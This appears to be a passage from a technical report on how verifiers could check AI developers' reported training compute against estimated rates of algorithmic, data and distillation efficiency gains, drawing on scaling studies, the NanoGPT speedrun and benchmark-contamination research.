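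The same commenter thought the method was unreliable because its results varied so much between thresholds. With only the most trusted compute estimates, the yearly falls ranged from 1.2-fold to 19,400-fold. Scher answered that most of the individual lines were still steeper than the threefold rate he had believed before, so he had reason to raise his estimate even if he couldn't say by exactly how much. That seems fair, though it supports a yearly rate above threefold much better than it supports a rate of 60-fold.

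Other problems push the estimate upward. Newer models are more likely to have seen benchmark questions in training, and their developers have had longer to optimise for the tests. The index also includes tasks, such as using software tools, that nobody was training models to do in 2023, which makes older models look worse than they were. And because the method uses the lowest compute figure at each score, it tends to select figures that are too low by mistake. An early version gave a rate of about 200-fold because Epoch's database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

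Scher's own forecast was lower than his headline estimate. He expected catch-up of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic declined his offer of a bet but forecast the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model a year later, with a central figure that implied a nearly 13-fold fall. They disagreed more about how to describe the fall than about its likely size. The critic thought that a fall measured this way overstates algorithmic progress, since it includes benchmark optimisation and the shift of work from training to inference.

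A verifier has less reason to care whether a saving in compute came from a new architecture or from training on another model's outputs. If a developer can reach a score with a thirteenth of last year's training compute by either method, a report of that amount may be true.

### Three similar rates with different meanings

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that three estimates that seem to support one another agree only by accident, because each describes something different. The estimate by Ho and colleagues gives a halving time of eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses about fourfold a year, which is a halving time of six months. The third estimate is that the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality falls about threefold a year, which is a halving time of seven and a half months. The essay's author admits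 to having no experience of training language models, but much of the argument is about accounting and doesn't need any.

On this view, the eight-month figure partly reflects old discoveries that save more compute as models grow. If an architecture saves more compute in large models than in small ones, scaling up produces a measured gain each year even when nobody invents anything. Amodei's figure may include engineering that an outsider would already have counted as extra compute. For example, suppose a company buys more chips, finds that each spends more time idle, waiting for data from the others, and rewrites its software to restore the old speed. The company might call the rewrite a 1.5-fold improvement. But an outsider who estimates compute from the larger number of chips and their usual speed has already included that gain, so multiplying the estimate by 1.5 would count it twice.

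The threefold figure is for inference, the running of a finished model. The essay attributes most of it to distillation, which lets developers replace a large model with a small one of similar quality. A model that takes less compute to run may also have taken less to train, but not if its developer trained a small model for unusually long to save compute at inference. A verifier who applied an inference rate to training reports would misjudge how much compute went into training such models.

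The essay estimates that the core learning algorithm has probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and the correction of a mistaken balance between model size and data. It treats better training data as a separate source of gains and doesn't give an overall rate for it.

The essay checks this account using nanochat, a small project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy put the training cost at $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold saving. As a rough guess, the essay attributes the saving to 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold better use of the hardware and 8-fold better data.

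Only some of those factors reduce the number of operations. Cheaper chips lower the cost of each FLOP, and using them better shortens the training run, but neither changes the total FLOP. The remaining factors, 5 and 8, multiply to a 40-fold reduction over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate the operations needed halve every 16 months, while the cost halved every nine. The split between factors is guesswork and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so this estimate can't replace a measured rate. But it shows that a verifier who treated an accurate figure for the fall in cost as the fall in operations would overstate the reduction by a factor of fifteen.

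### The rates side by side

Newer work has not settled on a figure. Anson Ho's 2026 review of the evidence for Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, for all training compute, including compute used after pre-training. Ho says that his guess might change from day to day, and he finds it hard to reconcile with actual models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a steady 10-fold rate would make the newer training recipe about a million times more efficient, but their architectures don't look that different. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a recent open model that used about as much training compute and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison suggests a lower rate, between 2- and 5-fold a year.

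Tadepalli (2026) gives a lower estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which examines whether AI systems that automate AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration. He pools four earlier estimates to get 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold. He relies most on the one for inference, because he asks how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. Another of the four counts only gains that don't depend on a model's scale, and comes to about 9% a year. He finds that the published rates differ by an order of magnitude, and that this accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his result, more than all his other inputs together.

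Some of the ranges below are 80%, 90% or 95% intervals, and others give the lowest and highest results.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | 1.5–64× | Perplexity on three text-prediction tests, for models up to 2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, slopes from model families | 6× | 1–50× | Combined benchmark score, among the most capable undistilled models |
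| Same paper, pooled slope | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× | Combined benchmark score, among the most capable models |
| Same paper, most efficient recipes | 9× | 3–40× | Combined benchmark score, among models with the highest b |
| Same paper, direct matching | 10× | 2–400× | A narrow band of capability that an earlier model had reached |
| Scher, median | 16× | 2–30,000× | A minimum index score, reached with the least compute so far |
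| Scher, weighted mean | 57× | 2–30,000× | The same, with more weight on some scores |
| Scher, forecast | 20× | 2–200× | Catch-up over the following year |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2–50× | General capability, counting compute used after pre-training |
| Tadepalli, main input | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× | Score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, counting inference compute only |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | A mixture of inference and training measures |

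Policy documents tend to quote these numbers without the last column. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that efficiency has improved roughly 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60 times a year, a range that runs from pre-training estimates to Scher's weighted mean. Over two years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 9-fold at the low end of that range and 3,600-fold at the high end. Catch-up is the right thing to measure for the risk the paper describes, that dangerous models will become trainable on small clusters nobody monitors. The upper end is still a poor figure for planning, for the same reasons that the weighted mean is fragile.

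### Is the report typical, or is it possible?

To check whether a report is typical, a verifier compares it with a reference curve of the compute that developers of the same period generally needed for that capability. If the curve is old, the verifier has to update it by the average rate of progress. For large general-purpose models, the family-slope estimate of 6-fold a year is probably the best available rate, provided the curve uses the same slope. The estimate is based on benchmark scores and models near the frontier, which regulators also deal with. A reported figure far below the typical compute is a reason to ask the developer questions, but not much more than that, because half of all honest developers need less compute than the median.

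Whether a reported amount of training compute is possible depends on the lowest amount known to have been enough for the same capability. If one developer has reached that capability with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, then another developer's report of 4 × 10^23 FLOP is possible, even if unusual. The verifier can look up this minimum without assuming any rate of progress. The verifier needs a rate only because the latest record may be months old and the developer under examination may have beaten it. The relevant rate is how fast the record falls, which is the rate of catch-up.

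Suppose that a year ago the best models typically needed 4 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score, and that nobody had done it with less. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, a typical developer now needs about 6.7 × 10^23. The lowest plausible figure is 2.5 × 10^23 at Scher's median rate and 7 × 10^22 at his weighted mean. A report of 5 × 10^23 raises no question, because it is close to the typical figure and above both minimums. A report of 10^23 deserves an explanation, because it is nearly seven times lower than the typical figure. It is plausible at Scher's weighted mean rate but not at his median rate.

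Protecting honest innovators weakens the check. In this example, a developer with an ordinary recipe could use 6.7 × 10^23 and report 2.5 × 10^23, an understatement by a factor of 2.7, without falling below the more cautious minimum. With the 57-fold rate, the developer could understate compute by a factor of more than nine. Shavit's verification scheme aims to catch violations of a factor of two, which neither minimum can do. It therefore makes sense to use the average rate to decide whom to question, and to apply the catch-up rate before telling anyone that a report can't be true.

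Some evidence suggests that the best performance available at a given amount of compute rises more slowly than Scher's rates imply. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed thousands of open models and estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, this score was 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and 42% on GPQA. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the boundary.

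This may be compatible with fast catch-up, because the tests were short. Most of the periods were three months long, and even if the compute requirement fell 16-fold a year, it would only halve in that time, which would move the boundary modestly. The data also included many variants of the same base models, so a few unusually efficient new models could set records for low compute while the share of models above the boundary barely changed. Zhang and colleagues warn that the true limit could be higher if the data under-represent a better kind of recipe. Their boundary is thus a demanding version of the test for typical reports. A model above it is exceptional but still possible, because the boundary leaves out the top 2% of models. The difference between mathematics and the other subjects suggests that a verifier should keep separate curves for different skills and distrust old mathematics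 results first.

Neither test works well on a model that is better than every earlier one. No record exists for a capability that no earlier model had, and catch-up rates describe only what happens after the first success. The verifier has to extend the curve beyond its data and correct it by the rate of progress at the frontier, which is the hardest rate to measure.

Records are also much more vulnerable to false reports than averages are. If a developer understates its compute and nobody notices, its figure enters the databases as a new minimum. The next developer to understate its compute by the same amount will then look plausible. Scher found his wrong entries because they distorted his trend lines enough that he checked them by hand, but an understatement by a factor of two or three would probably not have stood out. A verifier should let a model lower the minimum only when there is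 evidence for its compute beyond the developer's word, such as a published parameter count and dataset size that someone else has checked.

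## Architecture and training methods: why the gain depends on scale

Using a yearly rate of progress assumes that a more efficient training recipe reduces the compute needed by the same factor for small and large models. Experiments suggest that this is roughly right for most changes, but badly wrong for the few that saved the most compute.

The factor by which a new recipe cuts the compute needed to match an old recipe's performance is its compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define this gain as a function of compute instead of a constant. If the old recipe reaches some level of performance with F operations, the new recipe reaches it with

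F / f(F)

If f(F) is 3 at every scale, the gain is scale-invariant, and a verifier can correct for it by dividing by 3. But if f(F) rises from 3 at 10^21 FLOP to 30 at 10^25 FLOP, that correction works only for small models.

### How the main changes save compute

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, so it loses whatever doesn't fit. A transformer can look back at every earlier token in the passage and learns which ones matter for the next prediction. It also processes all the tokens of a training passage at once, which shortens training by using the chips more fully but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

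Mixture-of-experts layers give a model more parameters without more operations per token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the compute saving is at most 2-fold. They took this figure from published comparisons because small mixture-of-experts models are hard to train and measure.

Another saving comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments. A better optimiser reaches the same loss after fewer tokens. The usual choice, Adam, scales the adjustment for each parameter separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the adjustment so that a few strong directions don't dominate. According to its developers' notes, which Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* reproduces, Muon got about 1.5 times more out of each token than Adam in small-scale tests and added less than 2% to the running time.

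Developers can also save compute by choosing a better balance between parameters and data. In 2020, an OpenAI study led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most extra compute on a bigger model. In 2022, the DeepMind study that introduced the Chinchilla model found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion.

### Rebuilding the historical gain by experiment

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which changes accounted for the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

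| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Normalising the signal before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44× |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training | under 1.05× |

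Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, predicts that the modern transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four of the changes since 2017, multiplication predicts a gain of 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. These measurements come from fitted curves. Individual training runs gave 5.9 instead of 7.9 and 2.7 instead of 1.33, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, but multiplication overstates the gain by either measure. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

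A developer may explain a surprisingly high score by listing several improvements that it tested separately. Multiplying the efficiency gains from those tests may give a figure well above the actual gain from the finished recipe.

The separate gains were also far too small to explain a factor of 22,000. Even with generous allowances for mixture-of-experts layers, better data and better tokenization, they came to a total factor of about 76 at this scale. The researchers therefore trained families of transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and families of LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each family.

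The LSTM fell further behind the modern transformer as compute grew. It needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. A transformer with the older components did not fall further behind as compute grew, and neither did one trained with plain gradient descent.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the paper uses as the budget of a notable model in 2023, the extrapolated gain over the LSTM is about 3,360. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer balanced by Kaplan's rule accounts for a factor of 352, and correcting the balance accounts for another factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, mostly from the saving assumed for mixture-of-experts layers. Because gains multiply, the researchers calculated each change's share of the logarithm of the total. Switching to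 transformers and correcting the balance together make up 88% of it. A factor of 6.5 between their total and the 22,000 remains unexplained.

The gain is much smaller for models trained with less compute. Gundlach interpolated the middle row of this table in a later essay, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*.

| Training compute | Gain over the LSTM, 2012–2023 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
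| 10^16 FLOP | 20× | 1.3× |
| 10^18 FLOP | 155× | 1.6× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,360× | 2.1× |

The bottom row depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train by the 6ND formula, about 65,000 times less than the 2023 budget. When the researchers kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP but varied the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap with the transformer. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the gain grew with compute, but only weak evidence of its size.

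Ho and colleagues had found little sign that progress changed the exponents of their scaling law. The two results may be compatible, because a statistical fit for steady change could miss a single jump when transformers replaced LSTMs. Older and newer transformers also had similar exponents in the experiments, and these are the models that a verifier will normally compare.

### One correction factor at two scales

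The scale dependence follows from the exponents. Suppose that an old recipe has a scaling law with constants c₁ and γ₁, and a new recipe has one with c₂ and γ₂. If they reach the same loss with F₁ and F₂ operations, then

c₁ / F₁^γ₁ = c₂ / F₂^γ₂

Solving for F₁ and dividing by F₂ gives the gain in terms of the new recipe's compute, which is the amount the developer reports:

G(F₂) = (c₁ / c₂)^(1/γ₁) × F₂^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

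If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is constant. Gundlach and colleagues found exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. F₂ is therefore raised to the power 0.39, so the gain grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

A verifier might have only an LSTM reference curve and correct it using a transformer known to have taken 10^21 FLOP. The fitted laws give a gain of about 1,300 at that scale, so dividing the curve's estimate by 1,300 recovers the right compute. Another developer then trains a transformer with 10^25 FLOP and honestly reports it. The gain at that scale is about 47,000, so the LSTM curve gives an estimate of 4.7 × 10^29 FLOP. Dividing by 1,300 leaves 3.6 × 10^26, which is 36 times the true figure, and the developer appears to have hidden 97% of its compute. A verifier who calibrated the correction at 10^25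 FLOP and applied it at 10^21 would make the opposite error and miss a 36-fold understatement.

Differences in the exponent much smaller than the one between LSTMs and transformers also cause trouble, which matters because nobody would check a current model against an LSTM. If a new recipe's exponent is 10% higher than the old one's, the right correction changes by a factor of 2.5 between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, more than the factor of two that Shavit's scheme is designed to catch. The researchers treat the exponents of the older and newer transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, as practically equal, but the correction between them would still change by a factor of 1.5 across that range if the fits held that far.

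Any quoted gain of this kind also needs to specify which model's compute it refers to. The combined factor of about 1,300 for transformers and better balance fits the published curves if the transformer used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the LSTM used that amount, the factor is only a little over 200.

### When the balance between parameters and data is wrong

The change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's shows that a gain can grow with compute even when the architecture stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues wrote Kaplan's recommendation as

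N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × F^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 × F^0.27

where N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, this gives a model with 6.4 trillion parameters and only 260 billion tokens to learn from. The Chinchilla law gives about 120 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens.

The researchers assumed the Chinchilla law is correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan. Their formula puts the gain from rebalancing at 1.8 for a Kaplan-style run of 10^21 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 46 at 10^25. The figure for 10^25 is hypothetical, since developers had reason to abandon Kaplan's rule long before they could afford such a run. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many older models followed, so it is uncertain how much this change contributed to past progress.

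Later studies traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of the models in his experiments. The two rules perform similarly within the range he tested. A verifier who measures a correction only on models that take little compute to train could make the same mistake.

### Fast progress against one baseline and none against another

Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with the same recipe and ever more compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the recipe's efficiency relative to an LSTM would improve by about 63% a year, even though the company has invented nothing new, because the LSTM would fall further behind at each new scale. The recipe's advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay constant at 2-fold.

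A capability check should measure efficiency gains relative to the recipe behind its reference curve. The slope of a curve fitted to recent transformers already includes their advantage over LSTMs, which grows with scale. A verifier who then applies a historical rate measured partly against LSTMs corrects for that advantage twice. If recipes improved 1.4-fold in a year relative to the curve, but the verifier divided the curve's compute estimate by the 2.8-fold annual rate from Ho and colleagues, a developer could report half its true compute and pass.

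Scale dependence also weakens the case for correcting a curve by date. If compute budgets stopped growing, the part of measured progress that comes from scale would stop too, but a date-based correction would keep growing. In any given year, a large model may also need a larger correction than a small one.

Gundlach and colleagues cover only changes up to 2023. They note that researchers have since found better ways to choose the number of experts as mixture-of-experts models grow, which might bring gains that depend on scale. The constant 2-fold saving they assume for these models could therefore be too low for the largest recent ones.

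### A fixed target: the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that Keller Jordan started in 2024, lets outsiders follow efficiency gains one change at a time. Competitors train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, roughly matching the smallest GPT-2. Everyone uses the same data and a machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, and the fastest run takes the record.

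The original program needed 45 minutes in May 2024. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a June post included in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), Yiping Wang reported a further improvement from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. That would make the speedup about 35-fold, although a social-media post is weaker evidence than the competition's own list of records.

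A 31-fold gain in 22 months is more than sixfold a year, but much of it came from catching up with existing methods. METR classified the records with help from an AI system and attributed a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contributors imported directly from papers or software libraries. Adapted ideas added a factor of 3.0, and newly invented ones only 1.6. A leading developer could already have been using most of the imported ideas in 2024. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* measures from the original GPT-2 of 2019 instead and gives a rate of about 1.6-fold a year. This is well below the other estimates for language models, partly because the competition fixes the training data and model size, so contributors cannot save compute by changing either.

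### Fewer operations or faster operations

The speedrun measures time, whereas a compute report counts operations. Since the number of parameters is fixed, operations are proportional to training tokens under the 6ND formula. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) gives the token count for the October record below, and Ecosyste.ms gives the other token counts.

| Record | Time | Training tokens | Tokens per minute |
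|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | 10 billion | 222 million |
| 11 October 2024 | 22.3 min | 3.25 billion | 146 million |
| 8 November 2024 | 7.8 min | 1.7 billion | 218 million |

By October, contributors had cut the operations threefold but the time only twofold, because the new program processed each token more slowly. Engineering then helped recover the lost speed. According to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), spreading Muon's extra work across the chips cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes, a newer version of PyTorch cut it to 12.0, and lower-precision arithmetic later cut it from 8.2 to 7.8. Together, these three steps cut the time by a factor of 1.3.

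In his essay, Gundlach nevertheless attributes a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole competition to savings other than fewer operations. The figure is rough because he had AI models estimate the operations in each record. It is probably also a net figure, with some of the engineering only offsetting training methods that were more effective but slower. The starting program was already well optimised. He estimates that better hardware use cut the cost by a factor of a little over 2 between GPT-2's training in 2019 and a replication in 2024, with a large margin of error.

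Engineering can matter more over shorter periods. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists rough savings from 2025 that add up to 19 seconds for machine-learning ideas and 9 seconds for engineering. *Aster* (February 2026) described an AI system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining the low-level programs that load data into the chip and avoiding unnecessary recalculation. A developer who made the same changes would finish sooner and pay less but report the same 6ND total. A count taken from the hardware would fall, because it includes repeated calculations.

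Large developers pursue both kinds of saving. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine of them needed almost no compute to develop, because a method that produces the same mathematical result faster doesn't require a full training run to test. A verifier should leave such methods out of G. They do make larger runs affordable, and a larger run has a higher 6ND total.

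### Which small-scale gains survive at larger scale

Jordan's team tried the speedrun recipe of October 2024 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the usual size. Training it to match the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, cost $233. An earlier replication had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. By then, the recipe trained the small model about 3.5 times faster than the original program did. The two comparisons use different measures, but they suggest that much of the gain carried over to the larger model. The team acknowledges in its notes that some of the speedrun's methods probably won't work at larger scales.

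Muon has spread furthest. METR notes that two large models from Chinese developers, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, were trained with versions of it. *Turbo-Muon* (2025), which aims to cut Muon's running time, reports faster training steps in a simulated run with 1.3 billion parameters. Adoption by large developers suggests that Muon is useful at their scale, but it doesn't show how many operations Muon saves there, so a verifier can't assume that the 1.5-fold gain from the small tests still applies.

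Further gains on the small target are cheap. In July 2026, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific speedrun contributors and estimated that each additional 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400. If that cost stayed constant, halving the training time again would cost less than $200,000 in labour. A large AI company could pay for many such projects and publish none of them. Testing whether the results hold for a frontier model is much more expensive. METR notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before it is clear how well a pre-training method performs at that scale. Few outside verifiers could afford to measure f(F) at 10^25 FLOP, so verifiers will often depend on measurements by the developer whose report they are checking.

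## Data quality, synthetic data and distillation

The formula 6ND counts a training token from a textbook the same as one from a page of spam. If a developer replaces the spam with textbooks, the model becomes more capable but its reported compute doesn't change. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

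Developers have four main ways to improve their data. They filter out text that teaches the model little, and they remove duplicates so that they don't use compute on the same page many times. They change the mixture, for instance by adding mathematics or code, and some keep their best material for the end of training. Each method raises the height b of the reference curve, as a better architecture does.

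### How much compute better data saves

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to isolate the effect of data. They chose one openly published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using combinations of the two and between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, rather than by loss.

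The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and much more carefully filtered. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb cut the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the GPT-2 model recipe of 2019 to the OLMo-2 recipe of 2025 cut it by a factor of only 3.7. These gains average about 1.5-fold per year for data and 1.2-fold per year for models.

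Those two factors multiply to 44, but when Patel and Han changed the model and the data together, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores at one compute budget. As with architectural changes, though, multiplying the separate savings overstates the total, here by a factor of three.

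It is unclear how much of this carries over to large models. The study's biggest runs used a millionth of the compute at the EU threshold. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste, so it benefits a lot from careful data selection, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a developer who has to train on the same text dozens of times loses some of the benefit. On the other hand, some of the model improvements in the study exist mainly to keep large training runs stable, so small runs would barely show their value.

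The choice of dataset also matters. Models trained on The Pile, a curated mixture of 22 sources, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings don't help much with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Patel and Han expect The Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales because it is much larger. They left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts, both of which leading developers use heavily.

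Other estimates of the gain from better data differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues put it at no more than threefold, and considered even that too uncertain to include in their main totals. DataComp-LM, a large 2024 comparison of training datasets that they cite, claimed a tenfold saving for its best dataset, DCLM-Baseline. In the same study, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also note that better data may change the exponent of a scaling law, in which case the saving would depend on scale.

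Training on selected data at the end of a run can raise a benchmark score with little extra compute. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter mathematics model that the company Paradigma released in October. In a side experiment, the researchers trained three copies of the model on about 6 billion tokens each of their best material after its main run of 236 billion tokens, then averaged the copies' parameters. This added about 8% to the compute and raised accuracy with step-by-step reasoning on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 59.2% to 80.2%.

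With the slope of 0.79 used earlier, that rise corresponds to a 20-fold increase in compute. When the researchers changed the test conditions, including putting four worked examples in the prompt, the score rose only from 73.4% to 81.5%, which corresponds to a fourfold increase. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the averaged model scored 63.5% when answering directly, compared with 80.5% for the original. Prignano and colleagues suspect that their example problems were in the wrong style for GSM8K. A verifier who tested these two models could therefore infer very different compute ratios depending on the choice of benchmark and prompt.

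### Practising for the test

Better data in general should raise scores on many kinds of test, but data that resembles one test raises the score on that test, and therefore the implied compute, without a matching gain elsewhere. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish this from leaking the benchmark's questions in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A developer may use none of the benchmark's questions but fill the training data with exercises of the same type, or choose datasets by checking which ones raise benchmark scores. The researchers consider this legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

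They compared 56 base models and split them at November 2023, because technical reports begin to describe such practices at about that time. At equal pre-training compute, the newer models scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. From a starting score of 50%, and using the 0.79 slope, the MMLU gap corresponds to about 2.3 times as much compute and the GSM8K gap to about 10 times. The conversion is rough because slopes differ between benchmarks.

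The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark, going through each set three times. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 examples from other multiple-choice tests, a total of 30 million tokens, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The multiple-choice fine-tuning would add less than 0.005% to Llama-2 7B's training tokens. After fine-tuning, the newer models had no statistically significant lead on either benchmark. The older models had improved a great deal, some of them from random guessing, and the newer ones only a little.

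Two further experiments support the explanation that the newer models had been trained more on this kind of task. In the first, the researchers compared two groups of older models and fine-tuned only one group on the task. This produced a gap much like the one between old and new models, and giving both groups more training on the task removed it. In the second, they changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. These are normally scored by which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the text, and in that format the newer models had no advantage. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, a large gap appeared. Converting MMLU to the continuation format removed its gap, which indicates that much of the newer models' apparent advantage in knowledge was skill at multiple-choice questions.

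After the adjustment, the apparent gain in performance per unit of compute since November 2023 shrank by a factor of six. That factor describes the area between two curves on a graph of accuracy against compute, so a verifier can't use it to correct a yearly rate of progress. The adjustment also made compute a better predictor of MMLU scores. Among the older models, compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before training on 64,000 examples and 95% afterward.

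A model that has learned to solve word problems can solve them however it learned, which matters if the regulator cares about that particular skill. But the score doesn't help a verifier infer compute, because a few hundred million tokens of practice can raise it as much as several times more pre-training. Giving models equal practice fixes this only where suitable training material exists and the evaluator can fine-tune the model. Proprietary practice data is harder for an evaluator to match.

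Some of the measured gains from data quality are probably of this kind. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues observe that DCLM-Baseline's creators filtered web pages by comparing them with a popular post-training dataset, so the "higher quality" text may partly be text that resembles test tasks. Patel and Han's 12-fold saving also comes mostly from multiple-choice benchmarks, and they acknowledge that coding or problem-solving tests would give very different numbers.

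Specialised models are the easiest to recognise. Limite 1B scores 94% on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but when its developers prompted it for a simple explanation of photosynthesis, its output began to describe cell division. Tests in several unrelated fields would immediately expose such a model. A general-purpose model with extra training for every popular benchmark is much harder to detect.

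### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer runs an already trained model, the teacher, on a body of text. At each position, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developer trains a second model, the student, to reproduce those probabilities. Ordinary text gives the student one correct token per position, while the teacher's probabilities also show how plausible the other tokens were. The student therefore learns more from each token it processes.

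Synthetic data passes on less information than the teacher model's output probabilities, but it is easier to obtain. The teacher generates problems, solutions or textbook-style explanations, and the developer discards the bad ones and trains the student model on the rest as ordinary text. This requires only the teacher's text output, so the developer can use a teacher available to it only through a paid service.

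Both methods split the computation into three parts:

F_total = F_student + F_generation + s × F_teacher

F_student is the compute used to train the student. F_generation is the compute used to run the teacher, roughly two operations per parameter for each token, and F_teacher is the compute used to train the teacher. The factor s, from 0 to 1, is the share of F_teacher that whoever counts the compute assigns to this student.

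Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, reports that DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold reduction in compute if s is 0, but if s is 1, the project used at least 3% more compute than BERT alone. If the teacher's compute were divided equally among ten such students, each would account for about 13% of BERT's compute. Distillation saves compute for the second developer, but it saves compute overall only if the teacher was worth training anyway or has many students.

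Running the teacher often takes relatively little compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on an unusually large share of such data, took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. A report that omitted this would be too low by perhaps a quarter, which is within the factor of two that Shavit's scheme tolerates. But the 25% excludes the compute OpenAI used to train the teacher, GPT-4o, which is a stronger model than phi-4.

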